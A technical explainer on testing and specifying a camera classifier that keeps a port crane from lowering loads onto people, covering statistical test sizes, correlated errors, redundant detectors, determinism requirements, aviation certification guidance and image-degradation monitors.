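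Zhao and colleagues demonstrated a prototype on simplified case studies. The method is difficult to apply to images because the number of cells grows so fast with the number of pixels. Even at 10 by 10 pixels with two brightness levels, there are about 10³⁰ possible images, so a team has to estimate the profile from a sample. The result depends on how well that sample represents actual use. If the port's images contain no foam, the estimated profile will give foam little or no weight, however badly the classifier handles it.

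### How many images without a failure

Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes on n test images from wet nights. Its true error rate p may still be above zero. If the images are independent, the chance of seeing no mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance is 5%, and for large n it is close to

p = 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a classifier makes no mistakes on n independent images, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. To claim an error rate below 1% on wet nights, a port would therefore need about 300 independent wet-night images classified without a mistake, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If one image in a hundred comes from a wet night, the port would have to collect about 30,000 images at random to get those 300. For a condition that makes up 0.01% of use, it would need about 3 million, so testers have to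 collect images of rare conditions deliberately.

The 95% means that a classifier with an error rate of 1% or more would pass at most about one such test in 20. It is not the probability that a classifier that passed has an error rate below 1%.

A good classifier can also fail the test. One with a true error rate of 0.5% gets through 300 images without a mistake only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% does so 74% of the time. The port can allow for a few mistakes if it plans a larger test in advance. To support the same claim, it needs about 475 images if it allows one mistake and about 630 if it allows two. If the developers retrain the classifier to correct a mistake, they need new images for the next test.

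Testing several conditions increases the risk that a classifier passes at least one of them by luck. Suppose the port tests the nine settings that covered every pair of its factors, with 300 images each, and the true error rate is 1% in all of them. The chance that the classifier passes at least one setting without a mistake is then about 36%. To keep that chance at 5%, the port needs to test about 520 images per setting.

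### Why 300 video frames are not 300 tests

Frames from one occasion are near-copies, so the classifier's errors on them tend to occur together. If a drop on the lens covers the person, the classifier may be wrong in nearly all of the frames. A five-minute video with 300 frames is therefore closer to one test than to 300 separate tests.

A common correction estimates how many independent images a set is worth. If each occasion supplies m frames, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same occasion, then

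effective number = total number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A set of 300 frames, 30 from each of ten nights, is equivalent to about 19 independent images if the correlation ρ is 0.5. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of roughly 15% on the error rate, instead of 1%. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the set to the equivalent of only 77 images and raises the limit to about 4%. A set without any mistakes gives no information about ρ, so the port has to estimate it from earlier tests in which the classifier made mistakes.

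The same correlation weakens a safety rule that relies on repeated labels. The port might let the crane lower a load only after five "clear" labels in a row. If the classifier misses a person in 1% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is one in ten billion. If the misses happen because a drop covers the person in all five images, the chance stays close to 1%.

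Few ports can wait for 300 separate wet nights, but staff can stage the test by rinsing and respraying the window, moving the dummy and changing its clothes before each picture. This makes the drops and positions roughly independent from one picture to the next, but all the pictures share one hose, one lamp arrangement and one batch of sea water. The port can then claim an error rate below 1% for the staged condition, but it still needs the comparison described earlier with real wet nights.

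### Estimating the chance of a new kind of condition

The risk sum has no term for a condition that nobody listed. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the rarest entries in a log to estimate how often something new will turn up:

chance that the next episode is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of episodes)

Suppose staff log the conditions during 10,000 container moves, and 12 kinds of condition, such as a fire drill or a swarm of insects, each occur exactly once. The next move then has about a 0.12% chance of involving a kind not yet logged.

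This works because the kind of an episode removed from the log would be missing from the other 9,999 only if that kind had occurred exactly once. That is true of 12 of the 10,000 episodes.

The count of 12 is small, so the estimate is rough, and values from about 0.06% to 0.2% would fit the log. It also depends on several assumptions:

- **The next episode comes from the same mix as the log.** A log from April to September contains no ice on the window. The first frost could make every move in a week a new kind, although the formula gave 0.12%. A second berth may have welders, low sun or a different crane, so the port cannot reuse the estimate there.
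- **Episodes are independent.** If a welder works beside the berth for two days, the flashes may appear in 40 moves. The log then counts them as a common kind, although they came from a single job, and the estimate is too low. Counting days avoids much of this problem. If 15 kinds each occurred on only one of 300 logged days, the chance of a new kind on the next day is about 5%.
- **Staff notice new kinds and sort them consistently.** If they file the welding flashes under "glare", the log will show nothing new. Splitting "insects" into moths and flies can change the estimate without any change on the quay.

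The estimate also gives only the chance of novelty. The classifier may handle the new condition perfectly well.

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) estimate how often a network that looks for obstacles in front of freight trains will miss one. They group images into classes according to how the trained network processes them, then test the network on batches of randomly chosen images. A class that made up a large share of the images would probably appear in these batches, so the more images they test without finding a new class, the smaller any undiscovered class is likely to be. As a precaution, they treat every image in an undiscovered class as a missed obstacle and add the estimated probability of such images to the measured miss rate.

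The worked example uses invented numbers because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed. It has ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, and results in 330 classes of misclassified images, each making up about 0.012% of all images. A team would need about 53,000 random images on average to find every one of these classes. Like the Good–Turing estimate, the method requires the test images to come from the same mix as the images the classifier receives in use.

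### When the required failure rate is very low

An error rate of 1% per image is a modest claim, and safety requirements are often stated in failures per hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for the failure rates expected of systems such as aircraft controls. If the chance of failure in a ten-hour mission is one in a billion, the average time to failure is 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running non-stop, testers would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure.

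Developers who correct faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement may still need an impractically long test. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

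These calculations treat the software as a black box, so they apply equally to a neural network. They assume a constant chance of failure per input, and Butler and Finelli note that a varying chance would require even more testing. Their argument concerns failure rates below about one in ten million hours, so it does not rule out testing less demanding claims. If the port wants at most one dangerous "clear" in 10,000 hours, then by the rule of three it needs 30,000 hours without one. Collecting those hours would take 3.4 years with a single camera, or about four months across ten similar berths. For a rate of one in ten million hours, a single camera would need about 3,400 years.

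According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did similar calculations for self-driving cars. The table gives the distances needed at 95% confidence and, in brackets, the time 100 cars would take to cover them, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

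| US rate per 100 million miles | Distance without an event to show a rate no higher than this | Distance to estimate the rate to within 20% | Distance to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
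| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The last column assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The comparison rates are from 2013. Kalra and Paddock point out that human driving also changes over time, which makes a fair comparison even harder.

Kalra and Paddock argue that road testing alone is not enough and takes too long, and they recommend also using simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies. Readers have sometimes taken their report to mean that nobody can test self-driving cars, a misreading that the blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* corrects. A larger fleet would shorten road testing. With 10,000 vehicles, the 275 million miles would take about six weeks, as Kalra noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), but that many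 vehicles would then be on the road before anyone had demonstrated their safety.

The distances show how much evidence a claim needs, not how safe any particular car is. Where the cars drive also matters, since 275 million miles in dry weather would provide little evidence about safety in snow. For the port, the table is a reason to count false "clear" labels as well as injuries, because false labels are more common and would give a usable estimate much sooner. A low rate of false "clear" labels would still not prove a low rate of injuries, since the few that occur could happen when people are under the load.

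### Combining several detectors

If no single detector can achieve a very low target failure rate, engineers can combine several and stop the machine unless all of them report that the way is clear. Peleska and colleagues calculated whether this would be enough for freight trains with no staff on board. Their target is at most 10⁻⁷ false reports of "no obstacle" per hour, or one in ten million hours. They argue that this is strict enough because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision, and they exclude trains faster than 120 km/h.

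Each detection module has two channels with different cameras. One uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. If the channels disagree, the module errs on the side of safety. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Each channel misses an obstacle in 4% of cases.
2. If the misses are independent, both channels miss it in 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of cases.
3. The train meets an obstacle or has degraded images twice in 24 hours, so one module fails about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, more than 1,000 times the target rate.
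4. With three independent modules that must all agree, the rate is 2/24 × 0.0016³, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, roughly 300 times better than the target.

The 4% is an assumption, as nobody measured the channels' miss rates on the proposed system. Peleska and colleagues cite published reports that put the miss rate of each kind of channel at 2% or more, and railway experts considered their estimates plausible.

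Whether the channels miss obstacles independently matters far more than the exact miss rate. Suppose all six miss the same obstacle in 0.04% of cases, perhaps because it is dark and half hidden by mist. That is a hundredth of the assumed miss rate, but it would produce 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, about 330 times the target. Meeting the target requires joint misses in fewer than about one in 830,000 encounters. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about 2.5 million independent encounters without a joint miss, or about 3,400 years at two a day.

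Peleska and colleagues argue that the channels are independent, partly because they have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. They also expect that in fog or a sandstorm, at least one channel will detect that its images are unusable and stop the train. They propose identifying which pixels each channel relied on and testing statistically whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

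These measures make joint failures less likely, but they do not establish a rate as low as the calculation requires. Two channels can rely on different pixels and still miss the same dark object. Light mist may degrade both images without making either channel report a fault. Butler and Finelli had already explained why testing cannot establish such a low rate. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 10 billion hours. But the true rate could be once in 10 million hours, and testers would probably still see no joint failure in 100 years. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict.

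Peleska and colleagues note that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as an argument only against random hardware faults, not against faults from imperfect training. They therefore rely on newer standards, including ISO 21448, for the neural network. Their analysis shows which quantities a railway would have to measure and how much it could gain from independent channels. It does not support their conclusion that such trains are already certifiable, because the miss rates are assumed and the independence of the channels is unproven.

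Requiring the channels to agree also causes more unnecessary stops. If each of six channels independently gave a false alarm on 2% of empty scenes, at least one would give a false alarm on about 11% of them.

The port can measure joint misses directly for individual conditions, where the rates that matter are less demanding. Suppose it adds a thermal camera with its own classifier and shows both systems 1,000 people in independent wet-night tests. The colour system misses 50 people, the thermal system misses 40, and 12 people are missed by both. If the two systems' misses were independent, only about two people would be missed by both. The port should therefore use the measured joint miss rate of 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 2.1%, instead of the 0.2% obtained by multiplying the separate rates.

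## What a requirement for deterministic behaviour can ask

A port's order for the quayside camera might contain this sentence: "The system shall behave deterministically in all environmental conditions, including conditions that nobody anticipated." (The sentence and all figures for the port in this section are invented.) Engineers use the word "deterministic" for at least three properties:

- The same input always gives the same output.
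- The output always arrives within a fixed time.
- Someone can state in advance how the system will respond to every input it may meet.

None of these three properties requires the output to be correct. A program that outputs "clear" for every image has all three and would let the crane lower containers onto people, while one that always outputs "occupied" also has them but would never let the crane move. The port therefore has to work out which property it needs and add a requirement about errors.

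### Repeatable output from a frozen network

Once the developers freeze a model's adjustable values, it labels images through a fixed series of calculations, so the same input gives the same output. *Getting to trust AI* (Flaherty) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls such a model "machine-learned" rather than "machine learning". A model that kept learning on the quay could label a stored image "occupied" on Monday and "clear" on Friday, and the port's test results would come from an earlier version of the model. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) reports on an aerospace industry project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA. The project concluded that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that do not learn after they enter service.

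Parallel arithmetic can cause small exceptions to deterministic behaviour. Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot hold 100,000,001, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among many small processing units. If it combines their results in a different order each time, the last digits of a score may vary.

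Adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change a classifier's score because of rounding, but this changes the label only if the score is almost exactly at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a score could be 0.0999999 in one run and 0.1000001 in the next. Developers can prevent this by fixing the order of the additions, which may slow the program down, or by using integer arithmetic, in which the order makes no difference as long as the sums don't overflow.

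A different processor or software library may also round differently, so developers can promise repeatability only for a particular combination of hardware and software. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) treat moving the model from the development computer to the aircraft's computer as a separate step. Engineers have to check that the model keeps its accuracy there, and measure its execution time and memory use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) produced the report jointly with Daedalean, a company that develops flight control software.

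In a requirement for deterministic behaviour, "the same input" must also include any state the system has stored. If the system takes a vote over the last five images, its output depends on all five, so a test has to replay them in order.

### An answer within a fixed time

A standard classifier does the same number of calculations for every picture, so a crowded quay takes no longer than an empty one. The processor's speed is harder to predict. Flaherty describes several reasons why the timing of GPUs varies:

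- They change their clock speed and voltage in response to temperature and power supply.
- Some repeat an operation when they detect that it has failed.
- Manufacturers sell chips with some regions switched off, so data can take different routes through two chips of the same product.

Manufacturers also treat much of the relevant documentation as a trade secret. According to Flaherty, the current advice for aircraft is to instead use field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task.

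A port does not need to know the longest possible calculation time if it enforces a deadline. A separate timer stops the crane when no new label arrives in time. If heat slows the processor, the result is an unnecessary stop instead of a late warning.

A frozen network can give repeatable output, and with a timer the crane will respond in time. But the port does not know which label the network will give when fire-fighting foam covers the quay, and would need a picture of the foam to find out. If the label is wrong, repeatability only means that the same picture will get the same wrong label again.

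### Two photographs of one scene

Because of shot noise, a camera practically never delivers the same picture twice, even if nothing on the quay moves.

Suppose somebody is standing in the working area, and the network labels each frame "occupied" or "clear", whichever scores higher. The score for "occupied" is higher by 0.3 on average, but sensor noise makes this margin vary between frames, roughly normally with a standard deviation of 0.2. The label is wrong when noise lowers the margin by more than 0.3, or 1.5 standard deviations. This happens in about 6.7% of frames, even though the network would give each of those frames the same label if it processed the frame again.

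Taking the majority label of five frames helps if the noise is independent. With p as the chance of a wrong label in one frame, at least three of five are wrong with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.067, this is about 0.3%.

Suppose a droplet on the window hides part of the person in all five frames and lowers the average margin from 0.3 to −0.3. Each frame is then wrong with probability 93.3%, and the majority vote is wrong with probability 99.7%. Voting makes the result slightly worse because the same droplet affects all five frames.

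Voting also takes time. With one picture per second, the third picture of a person who has just entered the area comes two seconds after the first, and a load descending at 0.5 metres per second travels another metre in that time.

By watching for labels that flicker between "clear" and "occupied", the port can tell that the scores are close to the boundary, but not which label is right. Two consecutive frames have different labels with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about 12.5% without the droplet. With the droplet, p is 93.3% and the probability is again 12.5%.

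### Label flips in ImageNet-P

Alongside ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich created a second test set, ImageNet-P, to measure such flips. They turned each picture into a sequence of more than 30 frames with small changes. In one type of sequence, for example, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. For m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is

FP = (number of label changes between neighbouring frames) / (m × (n − 1))

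For noise, they instead compared each frame with the clean first frame, because the noisy frames do not build on one another. The table shows approximate flip probabilities for seven of the ten kinds of change, calculated from the paper's results for AlexNet and the relative rates it gives for the other two networks.

| Change | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 30% | 22% | 17% |
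| Scale | 24% | 16% | 11% |
| Snow | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Sideways movement | 11% | 7% | 5% |
| Motion blur | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Tilt | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| Brightness | 5% | 4% | 3% |

ResNet-18 changed its label in about one of every six frames when only the picture's scale changed slightly. These are old networks, and the larger ones in the same study were steadier. Averaged over all ten image changes, ResNet-50 changed its label 58.0% as often as AlexNet, and the much larger ResNeXt-101 did so 43.2% as often. The test also has 1,000 categories, some very similar, and a switch between two dog breeds counts as a label change. A classifier with only two labels would probably change its label less often.

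A network that makes fewer errors on corrupted images may still flip, or change its prediction, more often between similar frames. ResNet-18 had a lower mean corruption error than VGG-19 (84.7% against 88.9%) but a higher mean flip rate (72.8% against 66.9%). The port should therefore measure flips separately. This requires no labelled images, only a few minutes of video of an unchanging scene in each condition.

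Training can reduce flips. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a method meant to protect against deliberate attacks. Although other researchers had already found ways around that protection, the method cut the flip probability by 41% on a version of the test with smaller images, compared with the same network trained without it.

### What a proof of local robustness covers

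Tests like ImageNet-P try out a sample of small changes. A formal proof can cover every change up to a certain size. For a particular image x and a limit ε, it establishes that

every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε gets the same label as x

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the pixel values. Inside the limit, the result holds even against an attacker who searches for the worst change. The National Academies report that such methods exist only for highly restrictive kinds of attack and do not scale to large networks. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing to verify these systems.

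The covered region can be small. For example, suppose the classifier receives a 224 × 224 pixel section of the camera's picture. With three colour values per pixel, the input has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose also that engineers have proved robustness for ε = 0.5.

| Change to the picture | Size of the change | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A mid-grey picture gets 1% darker (0.005 per value) | 0.005 × √150,528 ≈ 1.9 | about 4 |
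| Noise shifts each value by a typical 0.005 | about 1.9 | about 4 |
| A droplet changes 2,000 pixels by 0.3 in each colour | 0.3 × √6,000 ≈ 23 | about 46 |

Ordinary noise may already carry the next photograph of the same scene outside the proof.

A larger limit would not help. A person 40 metres away covers about 1,200 pixels, or 3,600 colour values. If each value differs from the concrete by 0.3, replacing the person with concrete changes the picture by 0.3 × √3,600 = 18. A limit of 23 would therefore include a picture of the empty quay. A network with proven robustness at that limit would have to give both pictures the same label, so it could not detect this person.

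Engineers can choose a more useful set of changes than "all changes up to a certain size". For example, they might try to prove that the label stays the same when the brightness varies between 80% and 120%, or when the picture rotates by up to 1°. But they must first write the change as a formula, which they cannot do for a condition they have not thought of.

The proof also covers only images close to one particular image, and it shows that they all get the same label, but not that the label is right. Ten thousand proofs about dry-day images do not apply to a picture of foam that is not close to any of those images.

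Proving that the classifier finds people in every picture would require a definition of "a person is in the area" in terms of pixel values. The National Academies, using a car as their example, note that it is unclear how to write such a definition. Without one, the training data serve as the specification, and they are always incomplete because no team can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on assuming that an image between training examples gets a response between their labels, but an image with foam in it may not lie between any of the port's examples.

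### How official and expert texts handle new inputs

Conventional aviation software must be deterministic in the strictest sense. Redman and colleagues explain that standards such as DO-178C require developers to specify behaviour explicitly and to trace each requirement to the source code. In a learned network, developers cannot trace a requirement to recognise a person standing in foam, because no line of code covers that case.

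European regulators have moved towards limiting the conditions in which a system's promised behaviour must hold. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data. It expects evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

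The joint report with Daedalean extends the usual V-shaped development process, in which engineers match each design step with a later check. The new process is W-shaped, with data collection, training and a separate check of the trained model added in the middle. According to Cima and colleagues, any performance guarantee requires that inputs in use fit the distribution identified during development. Such a guarantee would no longer apply once foam covered the quay, so the system has to detect when inputs no longer fit that distribution. The report contains no binding advice on certification.

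EASA's newer texts are also still proposals. The agency published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA did not include one in its September 2026 list of recent work. On 3 June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the draft until 12 August. Aviation law does not cover ports, but a port can use the same approach in its own contract.

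The FAA distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which keep changing in use. With a learned system, the model in service is the one that was tested, but this does not limit its errors on a new kind of image. Flaherty describes the FAA's work on a certification framework for AI, which starts with low-risk uses.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, addresses new inputs directly in its guidance for autonomous systems, SCSC (2022). One objective reads: "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." It belongs to the part of the guidance about how a computation fits into a larger system, where the aim is to tolerate faults. A separate objective requires developers to define acceptably safe behaviour for the whole machine. Together, these objectives allow the classifier to mislabel foam as long as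 the crane stays safe. The January 2022 edition of the guidance is not a formal standard, and its writers did not yet consider the objectives "proven through use".

For industrial machinery, the National Academies point to the general safety standard IEC 61508 and to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 document on AI and functional safety (safety that depends on equipment responding correctly). TR 5469 is an informational technical report that sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot claim to comply with it as a standard. The National Academies also describe UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires developers to support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. This approach suits a classifier better than tracing requirements to code, but the port still has to decide what to claim.

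### Requirements for a runway-sign classifier

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, wrote such claims for a hypothetical system that finds runway signs in pictures from an aircraft's camera. The researchers work at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center. They froze the network's values after training and set these requirements, among others, with numbers they chose arbitrarily:

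- The network processes an image within 100 milliseconds, and the whole system detects a sign within 500 milliseconds.
- It detects at least 95% of the signs.
- It works in normal light and clear visibility.

They also tested images with low light or poor visibility. The network passed on these images if it either detected the sign correctly or reported no sign.

That rule is reasonable for the simplest version of the system, which reads signs aloud to a pilot who can still see them. It would be dangerous in the version meant to steer the aircraft itself, which might miss a "do not enter" sign and keep going. On the quay, the equivalent of reporting "no sign" is reporting "clear", so a classifier that missed every person in the dark would pass the same test. Failing to detect something is safe only if the rest of the system treats the lack of a detection as a reason for caution.

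The 95% requirement also leaves out false alarms. Dmitriev and colleagues call the figure precision, but they calculate it as the share of actual signs that the network detected, which most researchers call recall. The network exceeded 99% on synthetic and real images combined. Only about 50 of the images were real, and even a perfect result on those would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%.

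Aviation software has a design assurance level, from A, for the most serious consequences of failure, to E. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that their method can meet all the objectives for level D. They assigned that level to the pilot's aid because its failure would have only a minor effect on safety. For a version that brakes the aircraft (level C) or steers it (level B or A), they identified gaps in the standards and were still evaluating ways to close them. A crane that relies on the classifier to protect people is closer to the braking system than to the pilot's aid.

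### Whether a learned classifier can comply

Some critics conclude that learned vision has no place in such roles. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It rejects the idea that people should accept less control or understanding just because a system is labelled "AI". The association objects to opacity rather than variable output, but its objection leads to the same conclusion about predictability, because people who do not understand how a network reaches its labels cannot work out how it will respond to a new kind of image.

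The National Academies find that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because they cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions and rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. They call for redesigning the components to maintain verified accuracy throughout the operational domain.

The opposing view is that the requirement needs to change. Some pictures contain no evidence of a person who is there, so no software could label every picture correctly. A vision program written by hand would be easier to trace, and its developers could find the faulty rule after an accident. But they would not have written a rule for foam either if nobody had thought of it. The port can instead specify how the crane responds whenever a picture does not contain enough evidence.

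The critics are right that a learned network cannot guarantee a predictable and correct label for every possible picture. A supplier who promises this is probably offering only repeatability. The port may still be able to use a classifier, because people's safety depends on what the crane does, and a simple controller can determine that. Replacing "always" with "usually" in the contract would make compliance easier without improving safety, so changing the requirement is justified only if the new version is strict enough to control the risk.

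### A new requirement for the quayside camera

The port could replace its original sentence with five requirements.

| Subject | Requirement | How the port checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The released software gives the same labels whenever it processes the same stored series of pictures on the specified computer | Replay 10,000 pictures on each computer, once cold and once hot |
| Errors inside the ODD | The classifier misses fewer than 1% of people in every listed pair of conditions, at 95% confidence | Test each pair on independent pictures |
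| Time | Each label arrives within 0.2 seconds of the picture; if 1.3 seconds pass without a new label, the crane's controller stops the hoist | Slow the camera's computer down, then disconnect it |
| Fallback | If the picture does not show the fixed marks on the quay clearly and in the right place, the hoist stops and the system calls a signaller, whatever the cause | Create disturbances that the developers do not know about |
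| Unnecessary stops | Inside the ODD, the system stops the crane without good reason in at most 1 of 50 container moves | Review the log of a trial deployment |

Without the last requirement, a system that never let the crane move would pass.

An error limit of 1% is not enough protection by itself. Suppose the crane makes 200 moves a day, and somebody is in the area during 1 in 1,000 of them. If the classifier misses 1% of these people for the whole move, a load comes down towards an undetected person once in 100,000 moves, or about every 500 days. The port would need a much lower limit or a second safeguard, such as a gate that stops the crane when the gate is opened. A second safeguard is easier to justify, because proving a much lower error rate takes far more test pictures.

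Suppose a person steps into the area just after the camera takes a picture, and the camera then fails. The last label arrives after 0.2 seconds, the timer runs out 1.3 seconds later, and the hoist needs another 0.8 seconds to stop. The load descends for up to 2.3 seconds, or 1.15 metres at 0.5 metres per second. The port has to start the check early enough that the load is still well above head height when it stops.

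For the fallback, staff paint high-contrast marks around the working area and store a reference picture. "Clearly" could mean at least half the contrast in the reference picture, and "in the right place" could mean within 13 pixels of the stored position, which is how far the marks shift at the port's 0.5° limit. Foam covers the marks, a welder's flash can wash them out, dried salt lowers their contrast, and a knock to the bracket shifts them in the picture. None of these causes appears in the requirement, so the crane can respond to a disturbance that nobody has listed.

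Some disturbances do not affect the marks, however. A droplet that hides 50 pixels covers about 1.3 metres of the quay's width at a distance of 40 metres. With marks 3 metres apart, it could hide a person standing between two visible marks. Placing the marks closer together reduces this gap, but people and trailers will then cover them more often and cause unnecessary stops. The port therefore needs further evidence from the picture, and it has to test how often the fallback fails to trigger.

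For such a test, the National Academies recommend a verification team that is separate from the developers and collects its own data. This team could stage 60 disturbances on the quay without telling the developers what they are. Examples include a plastic bag over the lens, a torch pointed at the camera and steam from a pressure washer. Each time, a volunteer would stand in the working area with the crane locked. The system passes if it outputs "occupied" or triggers the fallback, and fails if it outputs "clear" and would have let the crane move. The team should repeat each disturbance with the area empty to check that the system gives the correct reason for a stop.

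If the system passes all 60 trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on its failure rate. This limit applies to the kinds of disturbance the team tends to think of. As the National Academies point out, nobody can check before deployment whether the novelties in a test are representative of those to come. The team also needs new disturbances for each retest.

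## Detecting degraded images in operation

A degradation monitor is a component that judges whether the current images are good enough to rely on. The painted marks in the port's new fallback requirement serve as a simple one. The port can close some of the gaps they leave by combining four kinds of monitor. (All figures for the port in this section are invented.)

### Measuring exposure, blur and blockage

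The simplest monitors apply fixed calculations to the picture and need no training.

To check exposure, a program counts the pixels in the working area that have the highest or lowest possible value. Those pixels contain no detail, so the port might raise an alarm when they make up more than 5% of the area. The program should also read the camera's settings. If auto exposure has reached its longest permitted exposure and its highest gain, each pixel may have collected too few electrons to show a dark jacket, even if the picture looks bright enough.

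To check blur, the program measures how abruptly brightness changes at edges. One common method takes each pixel, adds the values of its two neighbours, subtracts twice the pixel's own value and squares the result. Here are two rows of pixels across the edge of a painted line:

| Row | Pixel values | Sum of the squares |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 50, 50, 50, 150, 150, 150, 150 | 20,000 |
| Blurred | 50, 50, 75, 100, 125, 150, 150 | 1,250 |

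Noise also raises the sum. If each pixel varies independently with standard deviation σ, noise adds 6σ² per pixel on average. With σ = 10, the blurred row would score about 5,450 instead of 1,250, so a limit that works by day could let blurred pictures through at night. The port should set a separate limit for each light level and measure at the painted lines, because bare concrete has few edges even in a sharp picture. Vibration in one direction softens only the edges that lie across it, while an out-of-focus lens softens all of them, so the direction of the blur gives a clue to its cause.

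To find blockage, the program divides the picture into tiles 100 pixels wide and compares the contrast in each tile with that of the same tile in a reference picture taken in similar light. The 3-millimetre drop in the earlier example affects a patch about 400 pixels across, so roughly a dozen neighbouring tiles would lose contrast. A parked trailer also changes a group of tiles, but it usually adds edges, whereas a drop softens them.

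A picture can pass all three checks even if the classifier can't use it. For example, a sharp, well-exposed black-and-white picture from the camera's night mode would pass, but a classifier that relies on the colour of the crew's jackets could misclassify it.

### Scores from the classifier and its features

A monitor can also use the classifier's output. The oldest method rejects an image if the highest probability the classifier gives to any label is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, it would reject the image that scored 0.88 for "clear" in the first example. The method needs almost no extra computation, but it fails when the classifier gives a wrong label a high probability. In the earlier example of a completely fogged window, training moved the score for "occupied" towards 0.02 and therefore the score for "clear" towards 0.98, so the monitor would accept every fogged picture.

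Later methods adjust the calculation or look at the features inside the network:

- **ODIN** rescales the raw values before the softmax step and slightly alters the image, which tends to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.
- **ReAct** caps unusually large feature values.
- **ASH** removes a large share of the feature values and adjusts the rest.
- **ViM** measures how far an image's features lie outside the combinations that are common in the training data, and combines this with the raw values.

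Researchers developed such methods mainly to spot objects that belong to none of the classifier's categories. Baek and colleagues used their ImageNet-ES screen photographs to test whether the methods also work on degraded images. They ran the maximum-probability score and the four later methods on a small classifier, EfficientNet-B0, using test photographs taken at manual settings.

The team first had to decide what a detector should reject. The degraded photographs' scores spanned the whole range from familiar to unfamiliar, so treating all of them as one or the other led to many errors. The team therefore adopted a criterion from Averly and Chao, under which a detector should accept an image if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. This also suits the port, because the crane doesn't need to stop for a slightly dark picture that is labelled correctly.

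By this criterion, the maximum-probability score and ODIN did fairly well, because their scores tended to rise with the classifier's accuracy. The relationship was weaker for the other three. ViM's scores rose steeply as accuracy approached zero, so it accepted many images that the classifier had mislabelled. On F1, a measure that penalises both missed detections and false ones, the maximum-probability score, ODIN and ReAct consistently beat ViM and ASH. However, ViM did best on five collections of unfamiliar objects and textures. A port that chose a detector for its performance on unfamiliar objects could therefore get one of the worst at detecting images degraded by darkness.

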